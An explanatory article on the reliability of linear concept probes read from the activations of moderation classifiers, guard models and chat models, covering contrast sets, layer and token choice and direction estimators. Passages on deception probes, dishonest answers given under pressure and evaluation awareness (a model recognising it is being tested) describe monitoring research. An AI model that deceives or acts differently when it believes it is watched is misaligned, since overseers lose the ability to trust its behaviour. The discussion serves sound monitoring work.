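# The reliability of concept probes read from the activations of text classifiers

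## What a concept probe reads from a text classifier

A concept probe is a small model that takes another model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output, and predicts whether a named idea is present in the text. The idea can be a threat, an insult, harmful intent or anything else for which someone can collect examples. Here the other model is a text classifier, which assigns text to categories, for example to mark a comment as toxic or to stop a request before it reaches a chatbot. The classifier outputs a category and usually a probability, but no explanation, and two comments may get the same probability for quite different reasons.

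The method comes from research on language. Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers began training small classifiers on word vectors in 2015 to find out which grammatical properties the vectors carried, and others soon did the same with whole sentences. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors for image models, which let users choose their own concepts. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) describe an early use in moderation in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, in which Nejadgholi and colleagues used these vectors to measure how sensitive abusive-language classifiers are to implicit abuse, as opposed to open insults.

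Moderation teams want these readings partly for audits. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that evaluations of a model's internals could expose biases that arise from spurious correlations the model has learned. A reading may also help explain a single flag by showing someone who handles an appeal, for example, that the comment scored high for threat and low for insult. Developers can instead build such concepts into the classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does so for a toxicity model with separate outputs for insult, threat and identity attack, but an ordinary classifier trained on the same data predicted better on every metric the paper reports. A probe leaves the classifier unchanged and adds little computation, because the activations already exist by the time it runs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that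 small readout models take little compute to retrain, and that the same design already runs in deployed systems under names such as moderation or safeguards.

### From a message to a verdict

A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, might receive the comment "Post that again and I will find you". A tokenizer splits the comment into tokens (words or fragments of words) and places a special classification token in front of them. Each token becomes a vector, which has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, according to *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025). The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at "find" also contains information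 from "again", "I will" and "you", without which the word would be harmless.

Each of these vectors is an activation. A ten-token text produces 12 × 10 × 768 = 92,160 numbers, far more than a verdict on the whole text needs. Pooling reduces the many token vectors to one. BERT's standard method keeps only the classification token's vector from the last layer, so that vector must contain everything the verdict requires, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares three alternatives for language models that process text from left to right. The last token's vector can summarize the text, since only that token has access to all the others. Averaging over tokens weights them equally and so dilutes a signal found in only two or three words. Taking the maximum of each coordinate preserves such a signal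 but is more sensitive to extreme values.

The pooled vector goes into a classification head, a small final layer with one set of weights per category, which turns the vector into probabilities. If the probability for "toxic" exceeds a limit the operator chose, the system flags the comment. A probe copies the activations at one of the classifier's layers and computes its own score from them, without affecting the classifier's output.

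### Three systems with readable activations

BERT with a classification head is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder gives every token access to the whole text, and fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled moderation examples to adapt its own parameters to the task. These models are small by current standards and are still used because they are fast. *Opir* (2026) presents a family of them and reports that their latency is a tenth to a thirtieth of that of guard models with seven or eight billion parameters.

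A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe, and it writes its verdict as text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) contrasts its model, which generates a label, with an encoder, which would compute scores with a fixed classification head. NVIDIA's current guard model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), can output just the label and a list of violated categories, or first write a short chain of reasoning for audits and policy reviews. The reasoning takes extra time and did not consistently improve accuracy. Because a guard model's verdict is a predicted word, the activations of most interest to a probe are those from which the model predicts that word.

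In the remaining arrangement, the probe itself is the classifier, and it reads the activations of an ordinary chat model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's chat model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since deployed such probes. How accurate probes are compared with a dedicated classifier depends on the task. Hazenoot and colleagues sorted sentences from company reports and news by whether they dealt with environmental, social or governance matters, and their best linear probes came within 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes as less accurate on their own than a language model that judges the text, which is why developers often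 pair the two.

### How a linear probe computes its score

Most concept probes are linear. The probe has a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in the activation x, and a constant b:

score = w·x + b

The dot product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 768, and training on labelled threats had produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −1.0. If the activation of the comment above is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), its threat score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 1.3. A harmless comment with the activation (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) gets 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.9. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts these scores into probabilities of 0.79 and 0.29.

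The vector w points in a direction in activation space, and the score increases the further an activation extends in that direction. A vector used this way is called a concept direction. The formula assumes that the model represents the concept as a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Early support came from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same result as "man" minus "woman". *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives another example, in which a model could represent "Paris" as a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, with no contribution from baseball.

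Researchers dispute how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for language models of the usual design, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. The weak version is hard to refute because it claims only that some features are directions, but this also makes it of limited help to someone interested in a particular concept. For example, evidence that sentiment is linear in one model does not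 establish that threat is linear in another.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. The survey describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A probe for "threat" may therefore perform poorly because the definition of threat is unsuitable, and the model may well encode a closely related one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that even where a direction for the concept exists, the weights that best detect the concept (the filter) can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept changes (the pattern).

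### Variance, covariance and principal components

The activations of many texts form a cloud of points, and the shape of this cloud affects any probe fitted to it. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, four texts might lie at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where each coordinate has a mean of 0. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean, which here is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5 for both coordinates. Covariance measures whether two coordinates rise and fall together. It is the average product of their differences from their means, which here is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5. This is positive, so a text with a high first number tends to have a high second number too.

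The dots form an elongated cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the dots vary most, which here is the long axis of the cloud. The variance along it is 4. The second component is at right angles to the first and has a variance of 1, so the first accounts for 80% of the total variance. With 768 numbers instead of two, the same calculation gives up to 768 components, each at right angles to all the others.

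Researchers often plot texts on the first two principal components to visualize the activation space. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) did this with Wikipedia passages written by people and by machines, and the two groups were already separate at layer 6. The components need not separate groups in this way, because they are calculated without labels. If the dot at (1, −1) were a threat and the one at (−1, 1) a harmless text, the two would differ only along the short axis and have the same value on the first component. A large variance is evidence that texts differ in some respect, which may be length, format or a single outlier dimension (a coordinate with values far beyond those of the rest).

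### AUROC, threshold and false positive rate

Suppose the probe scores three threats at 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2, and three harmless comments at 0.5, −0.4 and −0.9. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The threat scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a threat and a harmless comment, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

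To act on a score, the operator has to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 0, the example probe catches all three threats but also flags one in three harmless comments, a false positive rate of 33%. At 0.7, it flags no harmless comments but misses one threat. The AUROC is 0.89 at both thresholds because it depends only on how the probe ranks the comments. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason and because it is insensitive to the share of positive examples in the data.

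The same convenience can hide a serious problem with false positives, because most real traffic is harmless. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's language model Haiku labelled some 1.25 million comments from news sites. It caught 65.1% of the comments that were toxic under the reference labels, with a false positive rate of 18.8%, and flagged 22.3% of all comments. These figures imply that only about one comment in thirteen was toxic, and that nearly four flags in five were wrong. Haiku judged the text directly, without a probe, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier. Kramár and colleagues accordingly gave false positives the greatest weight when setting their probes' thresholds.

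### Three claims that rest on one score

Suppose the classifier flags "Post that again and I will find you" and the threat probe gives the comment a score of 1.3. An auditor might draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the activations contain information about threats, that the score measures threat, and that the classifier flagged the comment because of the threat.

The easiest claim to establish is that a concept can be decoded from the activations. This requires a good AUROC on texts not used to train the probe. It is also a modest claim. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered much information even from randomised versions of a model, so a high AUROC means little without a baseline.

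A probe's score may track a property that correlates with the concept, called a confound, rather than the concept itself. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* trained probes to recognise posts about the writer's own self-harm. On one of its two datasets, the false positives were mostly posts by mental health advocates, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The false negatives were mostly posts that used figurative language or mentioned self-harm in a legal, news or pop-culture context. This pattern suggests that the probe responds largely to the topic and its usual vocabulary. A team that removed posts based on such a score would silence some of the people who offer help.

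The strongest claim is that the classifier uses the concept to make its decisions. Belinkov explains that this is hard to establish because the probe and the classifier are trained separately, so the probe can learn information from the activations that is unrelated to the classifier's task. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained a model on data in which a property always had the same value, making it useless for the task, and a probe could still learn to predict that property from the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a probe can therefore only suggest hypotheses about what a network uses, which an intervention has to confirm. Steering adds a concept direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes the component of the activations along that direction. Both test whether the output changes.

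In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They split the model's computation into many sparse features and removed those that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's choice of next word. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every case and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. The experiment shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations even when the output depends on something else. It doesn't show whether this is true of any given classifier, because a general language model's next word is not a moderation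 verdict.

When the probe is itself the classifier, as in the Gemini system, its score produces the flag, so the score is used in the flagging decision by definition. The probe's reliability then depends on whether the score tracks the concept, since there is no separate verdict to check it against.

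## Choosing the examples, the layer and the tokens

The threat probe in the example above already had its weights. To build such a probe, a team first needs a contrast set, which contains texts with the concept and texts without it. The team also chooses which layer to read the activations from and how to reduce each text's tokens to one vector. Much of the probe's reliability depends on these choices, because the calculation turns any consistent difference between the two groups of texts into a direction, whether or not that difference is the concept.

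### Matched pairs or ordinary texts

The easiest examples to get are texts that already have labels, such as comments that moderators removed as threats and comments they left up. These are real and varied, and they resemble the traffic the probe will later score. But if the threats in the collection are also shorter and contain more capital letters, the direction will reflect length and capitals as well as threat.

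Matched pairs reduce this problem. A builder could pair "Post that again and I will find you" with "Post that again and I will mute you", which is also unfriendly and has the same length, grammar and topic. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the two comments share. What remains depends on the choice of harmless comment. If it were "Post that again and I will thank you", the difference would include general hostility, and the probe would probably give plain insults high scores too.

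Pairs take a long time to write by hand, so researchers often generate them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses 240 pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one matched on length, structure and topic. A language model wrote 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples. Automatic checks compared the sentences' length and similarity, searched for keywords and removed duplicates. A language model also judged the quality of the neutral sentences.

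Two sentences can share a template and still differ in many ways besides the concept. In one pair for ambition from *What are They Thinking?* (2026), the positive sentence is about athletes and gruelling training, while the negative one is about the size of a player's audience. Such differences average out over many pairs only if they are random. If the positive sentences regularly mention hard work, the direction will partly reflect hard work.

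A pair can also contrast two opposites. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) computes directions for 17 concepts, including urgency and threat severity, from about 250 pairs each. For three of them, the direction was stable but ran from one opposite to the other rather than from absence to presence. A direction from mild to severe threats, for example, might rank threats well but give a meaningless score to a comment that contains no threat.

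### The prompt around the text

When a probe reads a chat model or a guard model, the text usually sits inside a prompt, and sometimes the positive and negative examples differ only in the prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the prompt's wording affects the probe direction for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute this direction as the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how a prompt should announce an evaluation.

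Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, then paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing to get 36 contrasts around identical task text. One evaluation framing describes human supervisors watching the session live, and one deployment framing describes an agent midway through a job for a waiting user. Noël computed a direction for each contrast in each of ten open-weight models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

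Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings, each computed on a different half of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The gap was just as wide when Noël read only the last token, so it did not arise because the framing's many words dominated the average. A single task text was enough to recover a framing's direction with a cosine of 0.99. Adding texts within one framing therefore gives a more precise estimate of a direction that is largely specific to that framing.

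The scores were no more stable. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts at its best layer, and divided the variance in these scores among its sources. In the main analysis, which covered four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the way each model responded to each framing, so different framings ranked the models differently. When Noël kept the same evaluation framing and used three different deployment framings, the correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two published studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results lie within the range Noël obtained by changing the framing. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine framings, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

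These percentages come from four models. Two other model families showed the same pattern with different magnitudes. The finding is about the estimator, a difference of means computed from one choice of prompts, and does not settle whether models have an internal representation of being evaluated. However, researchers use the same estimator for refusal and truthfulness, and anyone who built a harm probe this way would be just as free to choose the wording of the prompts.

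Work on deception supports the result. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, gave a model the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and trained 2,000 probes to tell the two conditions apart. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the selection of tokens. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The small share for the layer is weak evidence that the choice of layer matters little, because the main experiment compared only three layers.

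The wording of the prompt matters less when it is the same for positive and negative examples. Hazenoot and colleagues placed labelled sentences in seven prompts, and the accuracy of their last-token probe varied by 3 to 5 percentage points.

If training and test data are split at random, the same wordings appear in both, which can hide a probe's dependence on wording. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports probes that detect whether a prompt contains an instruction to deceive. They scored between 0.989 and 1.000 with a random split, but between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test examples used wordings and scenarios absent from training. A fine-tuned encoder usually receives only the comment, so the corresponding precaution is to hold out whole templates or sources for testing.

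### How many positive examples

A platform may have millions of harmless comments and only a handful of confirmed examples of a rare threat. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples to detect either spam in the Enron email corpus or dishonest answers from a language model. The model gave these answers under pressure, although it had answered correctly when asked neutrally. They compared balanced training sets with imbalanced ones, which had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty.

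The extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes also caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC was close to zero. The linear probes used a weighted loss that gave the two classes equal total weight. Without it, a probe could do well in training by classifying nearly everything as harmless.

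The result was weaker on a second spam corpus, made up of text messages. For probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012, but the share of spam caught fell by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 spam emails, both measures fell. All the extra negatives were emails, so the probes may have learned more from them about ordinary email than about the absence of spam. A moderation team would do best to take its negatives from the traffic that the probe will score.

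Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, particularly when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and they suspect that the probes began to learn the generating model's style. Probes that compare a text with the average of each class suffered badly, so using a difference of means with generated examples may be risky. Spam is an easy concept for current models, so ten positives may be too few for a harder concept such as veiled threats.

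For more ordinary concepts, a few hundred labels can be enough for a probe to match the accuracy of the model's own yes-or-no answer. Hazenoot and colleagues found that probes did so with 100 labelled sentences in 8 of 12 combinations of model and topic, and with 250 in 11 of the 12.

### Which layer to read

The usual approach is to compute a direction at every layer and keep the layer that works best on validation texts. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four encoders and four small generative models. For each English-language domain or task, they computed directions from 250 safe and 250 unsafe texts and used another 50 of each to choose a layer. In every case they checked, the chosen layer's AUROC was within 0.015 of the best layer's.

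How well a linear classifier at the chosen layer worked depended on the kind of text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was above 0.93 for financial texts with every model. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated and often implicit hate speech, it was only 0.68 to 0.75. Ermellino and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not fully capture subtle forms of harm.

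They also subtracted the probe's weight vector, w, from the activations of unsafe texts, and the same probe then classified nearly all of the texts as safe. This cannot show that the models use this direction, although they present it as evidence of that. Subtracting a positive multiple of w from an activation x always lowers w·x, so a large enough subtraction must change the probe's classification, whatever the model does with the direction.

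The validation texts must be separate from the test texts, because the best of 30 layers scores well partly by luck. A small validation set also cannot rank the good layers. With 50 texts per class, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of 0.01 over the neighbouring layer means little. When Noël resampled the examples behind a published claim about the best layer, the best layer varied across 26% of the model's depth in the median case.

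Validation texts that closely resemble the training texts can also understate how much the choice of layer matters. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes at a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and probes at the last layer scored 0.52. On unfamiliar datasets and tasks, the scores were 0.27 and 0.06. A team that expects its traffic to change should therefore include texts from another source or period when it chooses the layer.

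Another reason to avoid the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier is neural collapse, which *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) describes. Late in training, the last-layer activations tend to gather around one average per category, and these averages line up with the weights of the classification head. In a classifier trained only to separate toxic from harmless comments, threats and insults would both move towards the "toxic" average. A threat probe at that layer could then get a good AUROC largely by detecting whether the classifier had labelled a comment toxic. One way to check is to calculate the AUROC among flagged comments only.

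Collapse is a matter of degree. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most layers, typically more in deeper ones, so a middle layer is not entirely free of it. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) shows that finer distinctions can survive in the last layer. After an image classifier was trained on broad categories, the narrower original ones could still be recovered from its last-layer activations. A last-layer probe for threat may therefore work, but the classifier's verdict is likely to be the strongest signal there.

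For probes on chat models, the best layer is often in the middle or somewhat later. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that a layer about three quarters of the way through a version of GPT-4o was roughly the best for tasks that included detecting harassment and violence in OpenAI's moderation data. Researchers can also avoid choosing a layer by combining several, but then there is no longer a single direction to inspect. Hazenoot and colleagues trained a probe at almost every layer and combined the scores, and *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a classifier that learns how much weight to give each token and each layer.

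### Which tokens to read

Suppose a probe scores each of the eight words in "Post that again and I will find you" and gets 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 3.0 and 1.0. The last-token score is 1.0, the mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 3.0. If the comment also contains 92 words that score 0, the mean drops to 0.048, while the maximum is still 3.0.

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. But the highest token score, which the example uses, can differ from the score of a vector made from the highest value of each coordinate across the tokens. That vector may combine values from many tokens and resemble none of their activations.

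*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports taking the highest token score. In texts that contain a concept, most of the tokens labelled with it score no higher than unrelated tokens, and only a few very high scores reliably indicate the concept. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5 to 10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded. Lower thresholds let in too many unrelated tokens. The table gives F1 scores for one of the paper's models on three text datasets.

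| Score used for the text | PERSUADE (written arguments) | El Capitan | GoEmotions (emotions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Classification token | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Goldberg and colleagues attribute this pattern to some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. These heads both read a concept direction and write along it. In their mathematical model, such a head multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by a factor greater than one, and the gaps among the highest scores grow fastest. Disabling these heads shrank the gap between the top scores and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

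On moderation data for harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing found that the last token worked better than the mean, and that taking the maximum lowered performance. They took the maximum of each coordinate, which is a different operation from the one in the table, so the two results for the maximum can't be compared directly. Taking the maximum did help after they converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a small number of active features. Each feature tends to stand for one thing, so its highest value in a text is easier to interpret. They also improved the last-token probe by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, especially when there were few labels. This requires extra computation and makes the probe depend on the wording of the prompt.

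A probe should score the same token positions that its direction was computed from. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions computed at the last token. Scoring every token with them and keeping the maximum score lowered the AUROC in every case. The experiment did not include directions computed from all tokens, so it is not evidence against using the maximum in general.

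The best choice also depends on what the score is for. Hazenoot and colleagues found that the last token gave the best accuracy for environmental topics, and the maximum for social and governance topics. The mean was the best guide to how much of a text was about the topic. In ten-sentence paragraphs, its correlation with the number of relevant sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93. The highest token score is a reasonable starting point for catching a single threat in a comment, and the mean for measuring how hostile a whole thread is.

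Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), one trained vector gives each token a weight, and a linear classifier scores the weighted average. The probe needs enough positive examples to learn these weights. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes trained on unbalanced guard-model labels did consistently worse than mean pooling, which the paper links to the shortage of positives. Training on many negatives, which helped Tyagi and Heimersheim's best probes, may therefore suit attention probes poorly. Long inputs cause further difficulties, covered in the section on live moderation traffic.

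### What to record about a contrast set

Small details can change a score as much as the large choices do. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in points such as which layers counted, whether special tokens entered the average and how the file marked line breaks. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other source. Anyone who wants to reproduce or judge a probe therefore needs a record of:

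- the definition of the concept, and what the negative examples contain in its place (neutral text, the opposite, or a near miss such as an insult)
- the source of the examples, with separate counts of real and generated texts and the name of any generating model
- the number of different templates, framings or sources, as well as the number of texts
- the properties matched between positives and negatives, and the differences that remain
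- the exact prompt around each text, including line breaks and any truncation
- the layer and the data used to choose it, the tokens read and the pooling method
- the texts, wordings and sources held out for testing

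## Computing a concept direction

Once a team has chosen the examples, the layer and the tokens, its contrast set consists of two groups of vectors. The team then uses them to compute the weight vector w, which is used to score new texts. Several formulas can do this, and on the same examples they can give vectors that point in quite different directions, mainly because they treat variation unrelated to the concept differently.

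### Difference of means

The simplest formula takes the average activation with the concept, μ₁, and subtracts the average without it, μ₀:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

For a yes-or-no answer, a builder can set the constant to b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2, which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. The calculation needs no tuning and takes almost no time.

The method relies on the two groups being alike on average, apart from the concept. Random differences between the group averages shrink as the groups grow, but they add up across hundreds of coordinates. Suppose the concept shifts activations by a distance of 4, and each of 768 coordinates varies independently with a variance of 1. With n texts per group, the random error in w has an expected squared length of 2 × 768 / n. For 50 texts per group this is about 31, while the squared length of the concept's shift is 16, so the cosine between w and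 the true shift is about 0.59. With 500 texts per group it is about 0.92. Matched pairs need far fewer texts because much of this variation cancels within each pair.

### Pattern and filter

The direction in which a concept moves activations may be poor for detecting that concept, even with unlimited examples. Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, which depend on the amount of threat in a comment, s, and an unrelated distractor, d, such as bluntness.

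activation = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

A threat with s = 1 and d = 2 has the activation (3, 2). A harmless but blunter comment with s = 0 and d = 3 has the activation (3, 3).

More threat moves the activation along (1, 0), which is the pattern. If the two groups are equally blunt on average, the difference of means is this vector. Used as a probe, it gives both comments a score of 3, because the first number contains bluntness as well as threat. The filter is the weight vector (1, −1). It subtracts the second number, which contains only bluntness, and leaves (s + d) − d = s. The scores are then 1 and 0, the amount of threat in each comment. The filter lies 45 degrees from the pattern.

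Steering should use the pattern rather than the filter. Adding the pattern (1, 0) to the threat's activation gives (4, 2), which corresponds to s = 2 and d = 2, so threat rises by 1 and bluntness stays the same. Adding the filter gives (4, 1), or s = 3 and d = 1, so threat rises by 2 and bluntness falls by 1.

The same mistake can mislead an audit. To test whether a classifier responds to a concept, auditors often multiply the gradient of its output (how much the output changes with each number in the activation) by the concept direction. Suppose a classifier's output is the second number, so it depends only on bluntness and its gradient is (0, 1). Using the pattern as the concept direction gives 0, which correctly indicates that threat has no effect. Using the filter gives −1, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that threats make the classifier less likely to flag a comment.

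Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how far apart the two directions are in image classifiers. They took the distinction from a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues. To have a true direction for comparison, they added concepts to images: a timestamp on some pictures of melanomas, extra brightness in some X-rays of children's hands, and a body part that defined the species of a synthetic bird. The true direction was the difference between the activations of the same image with and without the concept. Their filter was the weight vector of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that is fitted to leave the widest gap between two groups.

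The pattern was closer to the true direction, but the filter had the higher AUROC, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets. The neurons with the largest values in the timestamp pattern responded to timestamps, whereas the filter also used unrelated neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The size of the gap may differ for text, although the algebra applies to any activations.

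A team should therefore use the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to describe or steer it. It need not train both, because a filter can be converted:

pattern = Cw / variance of the scores

Here C is the covariance matrix of the activations, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. In the example, if s and d are uncorrelated, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0).

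The pattern also includes any other property that differs on average between the two sides of the contrast set. If the threats were also blunter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means would be (1.5, 0.5), and steering along it would add bluntness too.

### Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's discriminant computes a filter directly. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations within each group:

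w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. If bluntness has a variance of 1 in the example above, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, then Σ has 1.1 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The formula turns the difference of means (1, 0) into a multiple of (1.1, −1), which is nearly the perfect filter.

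The method assumes that both groups have the same covariance. If this is true and both groups are normally distributed, no linear probe ranks texts better. Σ is hard to estimate because it has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates, and the estimate has no inverse when there are too few texts. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry. In the example, λ = 1 gives the direction (2.1, −1) and λ = 10 gives (11.1, −1), which is only 5 degrees from the difference of means. Increasing λ moves the result from the filter towards the pattern, so a team that uses a large λ to stabilise the calculation may end up with little more than a difference of means.

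Fisher's discriminant is useful when there are few labels but many unlabelled texts. The covariance of all texts together differs from Σ only by a term along the difference of means, which changes the length of w but not its direction. A team can therefore estimate the covariance from unlabelled comments that resemble the contrast set, and needs labels only to compute the two averages.

### Logistic regression with a ridge penalty

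Logistic regression finds a filter without estimating a covariance matrix. It looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. With y = 1 for texts with the concept and y = −1 for the others, it minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when every text is on the correct side of the threshold by a wide margin. The second term, the ridge penalty, grows with the squared length of w. Without this penalty, the problem often has no solution. When there are more coordinates than texts, some direction almost always separates the two groups perfectly, and each doubling of the weights then reduces the first term. The method assumes that the log-odds of the concept rise linearly along w, but not that the two groups have any particular shape.

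In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of λ matters. Their procedure first standardises each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of the training texts, so a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice. It then fits a probe for each candidate λ, keeps the value with the best validation accuracy and refits on the training and validation texts together. Finally, it divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation so the probe works on the original activations.

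They compared tuned probes with other methods on six chat models and six datasets. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, tuned probes had an average accuracy of 86.6%, which was 3.1 percentage points higher than logistic regression with a fixed penalty and 4.0 points higher than a difference of means with its threshold at the midpoint. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, tuned probes reached 74.1 to 79.0%, depending on the model, while differences of means reached 67.4 to 72.9%. Logistic regression with the fixed penalty did slightly worse than the difference of means on this dataset in four of the six models. That penalty was 1 divided by the number of training texts, which is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library. A moderation team that trains a probe with default settings may therefore gain nothing by using logistic regression instead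 of a difference of means.

Gao and colleagues also measured stability by retraining the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the texts, and comparing the resulting directions. Averaged over layers, the median cosine between runs was 0.90 for tuned probes and 0.81 for probes with the fixed penalty. Differences of means were even more stable. These figures overstate the stability of every method, because two runs share about four fifths of their texts.

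A stricter check is to train two probes on separate halves of the data and measure the cosine between them. In the simplified mathematical model that Gao and colleagues analyse, if two independently trained probes have a cosine of c with each other, each has a cosine of about √c with the direction they are both estimating. A cosine of 0.81 between the probes would suggest that each has a cosine of about 0.9 with that direction. This check cannot detect confounds, since both halves of the data would contain the same ones.

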